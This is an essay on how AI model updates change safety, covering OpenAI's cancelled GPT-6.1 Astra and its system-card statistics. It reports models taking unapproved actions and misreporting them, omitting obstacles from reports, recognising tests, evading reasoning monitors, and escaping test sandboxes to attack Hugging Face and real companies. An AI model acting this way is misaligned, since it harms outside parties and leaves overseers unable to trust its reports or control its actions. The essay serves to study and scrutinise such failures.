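The trade-off exists because an agent should try to get past some obstacles but not others. It should retry a web page that fails to load, but stop if the page refuses access because the user has no right to see it. A model trained to be persistent may try to get past both. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding largely to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to models assuming that they may do anything not explicitly forbidden.

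A simple invented example shows how training against laziness could produce overreach. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and takes 1 point away if it catches the model breaking a restriction. Pushing past the restriction finishes the task 60% of the time, and the grader catches half of all attempts. On average, pushing on earns

0.6 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 points

If the grader also gives 0.2 points for stopping and honestly reporting the obstacle, training favours stopping. If the engineers then find the model lazy and remove those 0.2 points, stopping and reporting earn nothing. Training now favours continuing despite the obstacle, and the model has less incentive to report obstacles honestly.

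In this example, the engineers can avoid the trade-off by catching more violations. If the grader catches 70% of attempts instead of half, pushing on scores −0.1 points on average, so stopping is better again, even without a reward for it. So there isn't always a trade-off between laziness and overreach. GPT-6 Astra was both more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting limits.

OpenAI suspects that the cause is related to grading but hasn't confirmed it. According to 鲍, Jain said that the company would examine every stage of development, especially whether its reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks and their graders) were teaching the right behaviour. It planned to give the same base model more reinforcement learning, as a basis for later GPT-6 models.

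Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. OpenAI had some evidence of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, because it built the blocked-command and warnings tests after training that model.

A quicker fix would have been to release GPT-6.1 Astra with stricter instructions. The workplace results suggest this would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and its overall failure rate by more than half. Even with the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than twice as often as GPT-6 Astra did without it.

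### The smaller GPT-6.1 models

OpenAI did release other GPT-6.1 models. GPT-6.1 Sol came out on 29 September, the day after the cancellation, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra发布，评论区：拉完了* on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October. Schenck (2026) reports in *GPT-6.1 Terra makes a strong case for being OpenAI's best bang* that it performs similarly to GPT-6.1 Sol at roughly half the price.

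OpenAI documented Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI tested the model on blocked commands, warnings, the honeypot and deceptive reports. These tests covered both areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

Perhaps the regressions came from something specific to GPT-6.1 Astra's training, and the smaller models never had them. Or OpenAI may tolerate more misbehavior from a weaker model because it can do less harm. That second reason would be less convincing for Terra than its size suggests, because Terra can do professional computer work and could overstep while doing it. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reports that Terra, at medium effort, matches GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of such work.

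### What got worse in GPT-6.2

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and GPT-6.2 Sol, for everyday work. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be the retrained successor that OpenAI had planned in September.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the system card's main findings, including that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that measure work as agents. This suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the overreach, although the comparison doesn't show how much the new models had improved on the cancelled model.

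However, both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent that has to run every test on a program might be unable to reach one of the test servers. If it writes "I've made the changes and the tests passed", this may be true of the tests it ran, but the user will assume that it ran them all. This is close to the dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

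OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", presumably the test that found this regression. The test was fairly new: the two main deception tests in the GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September covered coding and broken search, and blocker deception was included by the October update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). OpenAI had a test for this fault even though it was much subtler than GPT-4o's flattery, which the company missed in April 2025 partly because it had no finished test for it.

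OpenAI also saw regressions in resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to bypass a model's refusals. In response, it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, presumably so that they refuse more borderline ones. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. A stricter boundary can block legitimate requests, such as those from security researchers, and may not stop a jailbreak that disguises a dangerous request as a harmless one.

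Two other findings make the good scores less reassuring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests are becoming more misleading, similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground.

Some invented numbers support this argument. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks that it thinks are real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured failure rate is

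0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

If a later version behaves the same way but recognises three-quarters of the tests, the measured rate falls to 4%. A version whose measured rate stayed at 6% would therefore be worse in real use. Whether this happened with GPT-6.2 depends on how much its behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

### Why one regression blocked a release and others did not

In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to treat deception and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch. It kept that promise with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has also released models after finding that some behaviour had got worse.

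| Model | What had got worse | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 update | Replies in difficult conversations about self-harm | Released it, citing good results with live users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty about its actions, asking permission | Cancelled the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Reporting known obstacles | Released them and disclosed the regression |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Resistance to jailbreaks | Adjusted refusals, released them and disclosed the regression |

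The size of the regression probably mattered. Jain's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" implies a minimum standard, which a model could still meet after getting worse. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so nobody outside the company can check whether its dishonesty was much worse than GPT-6.2's omissions.

Another likely reason is that GPT-6.1 Astra both took actions that users hadn't approved and then misreported what it had done. GPT-6.2 also gave incomplete reports, but its scores on agent work were close to GPT-6 Astra's, so it probably had fewer unapproved actions to leave out of its reports.

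It also matters whether safeguards outside the model can compensate for a regression. OpenAI's filters can stop some jailbreaks that get past the model. An omission is harder to catch, because a checker has to know what happened during the task as well as what the model reported. OpenAI does run such checks, and with GPT-6 Astra it began monitoring all external use of the model with tools to detect misaligned behaviour. This makes it easier to defend releasing GPT-6.2 with a known tendency to omit things, but the monitoring is less useful if the model is getting better at evading it.

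Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did OpenAI less commercial harm than cancelling a long-awaited model would have. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol arrived the next day. OpenAI hasn't given this as a reason, but a company under commercial pressure will find it easier to hold back a small update than a big one. GPT-6.2 Astra was also riskier to release in one respect, because it was the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for helping AI to improve itself.

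Disclosing a regression protects users less than blocking the release. A programmer who knows that GPT-6.2 may not mention obstacles it ran into can ask it directly what went wrong, but most people who give it work will never read a system card. Disclosure does let outsiders see the regression and criticise the decision to release. By blocking GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI protected users more but gave outsiders less to examine.

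GPT-6.1 Astra's new weights introduced two regressions, which supports the narrow claim that AI faults follow version changes. But the cancellation kept the model from reaching the public, so a list of public incidents would omit both. As a company's pre-release tests improve, its public incidents will cluster less around updates, even if new weights introduce faults as often as before.

### Who should decide

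Most commentators welcomed the cancellation. Baronchelli thought it strange to debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Barez called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when test results fall short, but wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published by the AI newsletter Transformer, Jackson (2026) also credits OpenAI but argues that no private company should make the decision. The best model on the market brings in money, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. Competitors may not show the same restraint. Jackson also distrusts OpenAI because its internal agents had broken into outside organisations that summer and it had been slow to disclose at least one case. The public has to take the company's word that it will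 fix the next model, and Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models before release.

Some people suspect that such announcements are advertising, because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson doubts this because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

Jackson's best evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, the model that stayed on sale. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

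OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own tests had found GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra did worse than Sol on a test OpenAI didn't run. Both results can be right, because the tests measure different situations, but they show how much a model's apparent alignment depends on who chooses the tests.

An outside reviewer could block a model that OpenAI wanted to sell, and OpenAI could still cancel models itself, although one reader replied to Jackson that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. GPT-6.2 is therefore a better test of Jackson's argument than GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI knew GPT-6.2 had regressions and chose to release it. A reviewer might also have approved the release, but would have had no sales to lose by blocking it.

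Reviewing models at release would not address all of Jackson's concerns, because most of the known break-ins involved internal models that OpenAI never planned to release. On the day of the cancellation, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a broader restriction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without third-party safeguards, 鲍 reports.

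## Safety scores before and after a version change

OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra's scores private, but it usually publishes a system card for each model it releases, listing the new version's safety scores beside the old version's. Unlike public lists of incidents, these cards include regressions that no user noticed or reported.

Many of the scores come from tests OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. Staff collect difficult conversations from real ChatGPT traffic, each model answers them, and a grader checks whether the answers break OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.95 means 95% of the answers were acceptable. OpenAI runs these tests without the filters that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the scores reflect the model itself better than the finished product.

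### How often scores fall

In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2 to succeed GPT-5.1. Each generation had an Instant model, which answers at once, and a Thinking model. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives scores for all four. OpenAI's August 2026 system card compares GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in ChatGPT. The table counts the tests on which each new model did better or worse than its predecessor.

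| New model | Old model | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 8 | 2 | 11 |

All four rows cover harmful or sensitive requests in text and images. The August rows also cover long simulated conversations and conversations with users under 18.

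In total, the new models did better on 35 tests, worse on 34, and the same on seven. Apart from GPT-5.2 Thinking, which improved on almost every test, a new model was at least as likely to do worse on a given test as to do better.

Most of the changes were small. OpenAI called only three of GPT-5.6 Sol's 14 score drops statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance. Those three were in gore, sexual content and the long conversations about self-harm. Luna's only significant change on text requests was an improved gore score. The GPT-5.2 card doesn't identify which changes were significant.

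That card also includes some scores for the previous change, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 Instant resisted known jailbreaks better than GPT-5 had (0.976 against 0.850), but GPT-5.1 Thinking followed the policy on cybersecurity requests less often (0.866 against 0.900 on real traffic). Deception also seems to have risen several-fold with GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fallen back with GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI ran automatic monitors over the reasoning behind a large sample of answers from A/B tests and found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's traffic. The rate for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 1.6%, which OpenAI describes as slightly lower than GPT-5's.

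### The largest falls and gains

In October 2026 OpenAI replaced the GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT with GPT-6 Sol for paying users and GPT-6 Luna for everyone else. The scores for these two models come from a Chinese news report on the October card, 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). The next table shows some of the largest changes from all the cards as failure rates, which make the size of a change easier to see. For example, when a score drops from 0.897 to 0.802, the failure rate nearly doubles, from 0.103 to 0.198.

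| New model | Test | Old model failed | New model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Hate | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Harassment | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Mental health | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Malicious instructions in emails | 42.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Questions about a missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
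| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gore | 17.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Sexual content | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Malicious instructions in outside content | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Sexual content | 2.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Emotional reliance, users under 18 | 7.3% | 26.6% |

OpenAI gave no specific reason for the lower scores for hate and harassment, and wrote in its summary that the GPT-5.2 models generally did as well as their predecessors or better. It did investigate the jailbreak result, and found that some of the apparent failures were the grader's mistakes, while the rest seemed to be a real regression on requests for help with illegal acts.

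In the missing-image test, OpenAI removes a picture from the prompt but still asks about it, and the model should say that the picture is missing. Some prompts also required a fixed format, such as a single integer, and GPT-5.2 Thinking tended to follow the format and make up an answer. OpenAI attributed the failures to the conflict between these two requirements, which explains much of the result. But the failure rate also rose, from 34.1% to 54%, on prompts that left room for an explanation.

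Sometimes a score falls because the new model refuses less. GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexualised text, and OpenAI added safeguards in ChatGPT to compensate. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the lower scores of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, saying they were more willing to answer informational questions on sensitive subjects. Staff who reviewed the unacceptable answers judged them mostly mild, according to 华尔街见闻, and OpenAI had added a separate filter for minors. Greater willingness to answer plausibly explains more failures on sexual content and gore. It poorly explains the larger fall, which was on emotional reliance, where the concern is that a teenager will come to depend on the chatbot.

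The big improvement on malicious instructions in emails needs a caveat too. In this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides commands in material that an AI agent will read and may obey. OpenAI drew the GPT-5.2 test from the same data it had used in training, and warned that the score doesn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

### Gains and losses in GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made the clearest overall safety gain in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI reports that it did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all the Production Benchmarks, and better in all six categories for users under 18. On the image tests, its score fell only for hateful requests, and that drop wasn't significant. It also refused fewer harmless requests, so the gain didn't come simply from refusing more.

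The gains were largest when the model was working with tools, as on the workplace tasks described in the last section. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, adds that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in the test with a forbidden shortcut, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. (The system card puts Sol's rate at 55.4% with maximum reasoning effort, so the settings alone can move such a score by several points.)

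GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), people and programs that read it learn less because the model is less likely to write down anything incriminating. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less rather than from better behaviour.

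GPT-6 Sol and Luna, a month later, improved on security but got worse on sensitive conversations. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol's safety score on severe biological and chemical threats rose from 0.954 to 0.980. Both models also resisted multi-message jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, regardless of how many attempts the attacker had. GPT-6 Luna worked around barriers such as "access denied" 15.9% of the time, down from 27% for its predecessor, while GPT-6 Sol's rate fell only from 34% to 28%.

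OpenAI was cautious about these results on barriers because the models increasingly recognised that they were being tested, and sometimes used that as a reason to break a rule. Most often they mistook an ordinary restriction for a planted malicious instruction and ignored it. This behaviour could make a model look worse in testing than in real use.

But GPT-6 Sol and Luna both became significantly worse on self-harm, with Sol's score falling from 0.934 to 0.896 and Luna's from 0.932 to 0.901. In the tests for users under 18, both models' scores also fell significantly on age-restricted goods and activities, sexual content and emotional reliance. GPT-6 Astra had just outscored GPT-5.6 Sol in those three categories, so models with the same generation number can change in opposite directions.

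### New models and repairs to old ones

The August card also makes it possible to follow one set of eight text tests through four successive transitions, ending with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Transition | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant to its May update | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| May update to June update | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| June update to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 0 | 6 |

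Safety scores mostly fell with the two moves to a new model (11 falls and four rises) and mostly rose with the two updates to an existing model (11 rises and three falls). The gore score, for example, dropped from 0.812 to 0.604 with the move to GPT-5.5 Instant, rose to 0.797 and then 0.827 with the two updates, and dropped to 0.765 with the move to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A plausible explanation is that OpenAI repairs a model after release, but some of the repairs don't carry over to the next one. If so, switching to a substantially new model carries the most risk, and small updates often make a model safer. GPT-4o's April 2025 update doesn't fit this pattern, and two transitions of each kind are too few to establish a rule.

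The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the June update on six of the eight tests, but better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant on six. The June update is the right baseline for judging whether the August change made ChatGPT less safe, because it was the version being replaced.

### When the average stays the same

A model's average score can stay the same after an update even if the model fails different test items. For example, the old and new versions could each fail 50 of 1,000 items, but not all the same 50 items.

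| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 920 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 20 |

Both versions score 95%, but the old version passed 30 of the 50 items that the new version fails. The change may not matter if those 30 items are scattered across harmless subjects, but if they all involve people asking about overdoses, the new version has a dangerous fault that the overall score doesn't show. The 30 improvements elsewhere don't help users who relied on the old version's answers to those questions.

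GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.916 over the 11 text categories, almost the same as GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.922, because a large improvement on mental health offset a near-doubling of failures on hate. OpenAI's table listed each category separately, so both changes were visible. Improvements can also offset new failures within a category, but the cards don't list the individual items that the old model passed and the new one fails.

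Developers can compare the two versions item by item, but they have to allow for chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. For example, a model that always passes 900 items and passes each of the other 100 half the time would average 950 passes. If engineers ran it twice without changing anything, about 25 items would go from pass to fail and about 25 from fail to pass. So the 30 new failures in the table could be almost entirely due to chance.

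Repeating the doubtful items separates the two cases. A model that passes an item half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing it ten times in a row (0.5^10 ≈ 0.001). If the old version passes an item in all ten runs and the new version fails it in all ten, the new version has almost certainly regressed on that item.

Item-by-item comparison also makes an overall decline easier to detect. Suppose 40 items newly fail and 20 newly pass, so the score drops from 95% to 93%. Treating the two scores as unrelated samples gives a standard error of about 1.06 percentage points, and the drop is 1.9 times that, just short of the usual threshold of about two. A test that looks only at the 60 items that changed gives

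(40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

which is well past it. The data are the same in both cases, but the second method ignores the 940 items on which the versions agree.

OpenAI similarly retests each new model, including GPT-6 Astra, on jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds. A list of known attacks is good at catching the return of an old fault, but it can't include a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

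### Small test sets and many tests

Some of the test sets seem to be very small. The August card doesn't give their sizes, but its extremism scores for six models take only three values, 0.943, 0.925 and 0.906, which match 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53. If the set does contain 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent drop of almost four percentage points means that it failed five conversations, while the June update failed three. Failures would have to more than triple for the change to be significant in an ordinary statistical test.

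The eating disorder scores for under-18s also suggest that "no significant difference" in these system cards often means the test couldn't have detected a moderate regression. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808, up from 0.635 for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI says that none of the differences between the two models in the under-18 tests was statistically significant. In an ordinary comparison, a gap that wide would be significant unless each model had faced fewer than about 50 conversations. OpenAI's statement may just be loosely worded, since OpenAI calls some of the other rises gains.

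Running many tests creates the opposite problem. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, each test still has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference at the usual threshold. Across 21 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^21 ≈ 0.66

or about two in three. On average there would be one, and it would be as likely to be a rise as a fall. GPT-5.6 Sol had three significant falls, more than chance would normally produce.

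The model's smaller drops in score may also be more informative together than separately. Excluding the under-18 tests, it did worse on 13 of 15. If each score were independently as likely to fall as to rise, a result at least that bad would occur about 0.4% of the time. The true probability is higher because the tests aren't independent, and a slightly more permissive model will do worse on several subjects at once. But a slight general decline would produce this pattern, and checking each score separately would mostly miss it.

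Two sets of scores for Luna's August version give a rough indication of how much scores vary when the model stays the same. OpenAI's August card gives it 0.974 for sexual content and 0.865 for gore, while 华尔街见闻 reports 0.971 and 0.867 from the October card. Those differences are much smaller than GPT-6 Luna's falls, to 0.899 and 0.812. Two repeated scores are too few to estimate noise reliably, but they make it unlikely that rerunning the tests explains the falls.

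Testing mistakes can also affect scores. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. Long answers also have an advantage on this family of tests because they have more chances to mention whatever the grader is looking for. On the version for clinicians, GPT-6 Luna's raw score was 11 points higher than its predecessor's, but its answers were about 80% longer. OpenAI's adjustment for length reduced the gain to about four points.

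### Test items that an earlier model failed

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. This makes the tests demanding, but it also biases the comparison in favour of newer models.

A test built from an old model's failures can make a new model look far safer even when the two are equally safe. Suppose each model fails 500 of 10,000 possible conversations, and 200 of those failures are the same. On a test made up of the old model's 500 failures, the old model fails every conversation, while the new one fails only 200, or 40%. The test leaves out the 300 conversations that only the new model fails.

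A fall on such a test is therefore stronger evidence than a rise of the same size. The bias is weaker once a developer has used the test for several versions, because the developer can train the current model until it does well on those items. The next model may then start at a disadvantage, which could partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol compared badly with the June update.

The bias is strongest for jailbreaks. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks that other AI models had written to beat OpenAI's earlier models, and it says the low scores of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected. Half the attacks came from a model whose attacks OpenAI had kept out of the training data. This helps show that GPT-6 Astra hadn't just learned to recognise particular attacks, but the comparison with the older models is still unfair. OpenAI's other jailbreak test, in which the attacker adapts to each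 model's replies, provides better evidence. GPT-6 Astra beat the earlier models on that test too.

The choice of test items also made a result misleading in the best-known early study of version changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but they tested only primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added non-prime numbers and found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime". GPT-4's default guess had changed, but it had never been good at the task. The study's safety result has held up better. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while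 GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%.

### What outsiders have measured

Independent tests can avoid some of these problems, because outsiders can give old and new models the same questions without having trained either on them. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports on eight models that accept both text and images, an older and a newer release from each of four developers. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and people rated the replies. The same prompts succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models than against the older ones, and slightly less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Despite this decline, Claude models were still the safest overall, mostly because they refused so often.

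An outside comparison can still mislead if the test changes between versions. Suppose researchers use one AI model to attack an old version and a different one to attack its successor, and the success rate rises from 3% to 9%. If the second attacker is three times as effective, the successor could be just as resistant as the old version. Testing the old version with the second attacker would show whether the successor is less resistant.

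Models have become better over a longer period at responding to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in such a crisis and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. The newer models responded much better to someone in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide badly. The study ended before OpenAI's August and October releases, both of which scored worse on self-harm than the models they replaced. Those drops are compatible with the longer trend. Even after its August drop, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in simulated self-harm conversations, well above GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.816.

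The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* is one of the few outside tests of a product just before and after a change. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert.

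The missing alerts are a fault in the software around the model, so a system card's scores for the weights wouldn't reveal them. The cause of the other declines is harder to identify. OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model 12 days before the launch. If the institute ran its first tests before that change, its comparison includes new weights as well as the new teen mode.

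## Failures that no update set off

Some of the most serious harm linked to AI models did not occur near an update. A developer could release every new version carefully and still face lawsuits like those over long conversations with ChatGPT, or break-ins like those that several companies' models carried out during tests in 2026.

### Harm from long conversations

*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* (Edwards, 2025) covers the best-known lawsuit. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had used ChatGPT extensively before he died by suicide that April. According to their complaint, Adam started using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it for months. His parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

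OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same month, that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI did not tie this weakness to any particular version, and it seems to be a latent fault that appears in long conversations.

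Heavy users would face more risk even if the model's error rate never rose. Suppose the model answers one in 1,000 messages about suicide badly. Someone who sends 10 such messages has about a 1% chance of getting at least one bad answer, while someone who sends 1,000 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). This model would score 99.9% on a test of single messages.

GPT-4o did change several times over the months that the lawsuits cover, so an update could still have played a part.

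| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Event in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o | |
| September 2024 | | Adam Raine starts using ChatGPT |
| Late March 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-4o | |
| 10 April 2025 | OpenAI extends memory to all of a user's past chats | |
| 11 April 2025 | | Adam Raine dies |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases the sycophantic update | |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI restores the March version | |
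| May 2025 | | Allan Brooks spends three weeks in a delusion |

The sycophantic update can't have contributed to Adam's death, because it came two weeks later. The wider memory arrived the day before he died, too late to shape months of conversation, although ChatGPT could already store selected facts about a user. The March update is more likely to have contributed, because it was probably sycophantic too and was live for Adam's last two weeks. It may have made a dangerous situation worse, but the conversations about suicide had begun well before it.

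The Raines blame a much earlier version transition, alleging that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to launch GPT-4o in May 2024. Checking whether that launch made things worse would require giving the same long conversations to the model GPT-4o replaced, and no such test is public.

Brooks, a Canadian who sued OpenAI in November 2025, became convinced while talking with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. This happened after the rollback, so the withdrawn update didn't cause his belief, though the March version may have.

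OpenAI's rollback therefore did not end this kind of harm. Going back further might have reduced the flattery, but nobody has shown that an older version was more reliable over hundreds of messages. Updates did more to reduce this problem than to cause it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. An October 2025 update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable answers about suicide from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI put its reliability in long, difficult conversations at more than 95%, according to The Decoder.

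Detecting the problem would have required monitoring that follows one person through a whole conversation, and ideally from one conversation to the next. Comparing average error rates before and after a release would miss it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates that move in this direction by helping the model detect risk that emerges gradually.

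But if the Raines are right about the 377 flags, the main gap came after detection, when someone has to act on the alerts. In August 2025 OpenAI had a small team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to hurt other people, and it could refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

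On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The company gave a fuller account a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each AI agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer without internet access, but it could fetch software packages through an internal OpenAI service. Agents found flaws in that service, used it to leave each other messages, and reached the internet through it. Some then searched other companies' systems for solutions to the tasks. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded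 four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read online that the grader also checked how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

The test conditions explain a good part of this behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

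(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI had also run the test without the instructions and safeguards used in ChatGPT. When it later added ChatGPT's harness and system prompt to a similar test, attempts to compromise infrastructure became rarer, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of those runs. All six used test environments from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for several developers. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, and Google confirmed three on 18 September.

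These models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most damaging case, the fictional company that Claude had to attack shared its name with a real company's website. Claude couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini also attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one.

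Irregular describes its incident with Anthropic differently, saying that the models had permission to use the internet and went beyond the intended scope of the test. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) gives the details. Sabin's source says that the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on the procedures and safeguards, which would explain both accounts.

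Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given it access. The company blamed both its own security and the models' willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

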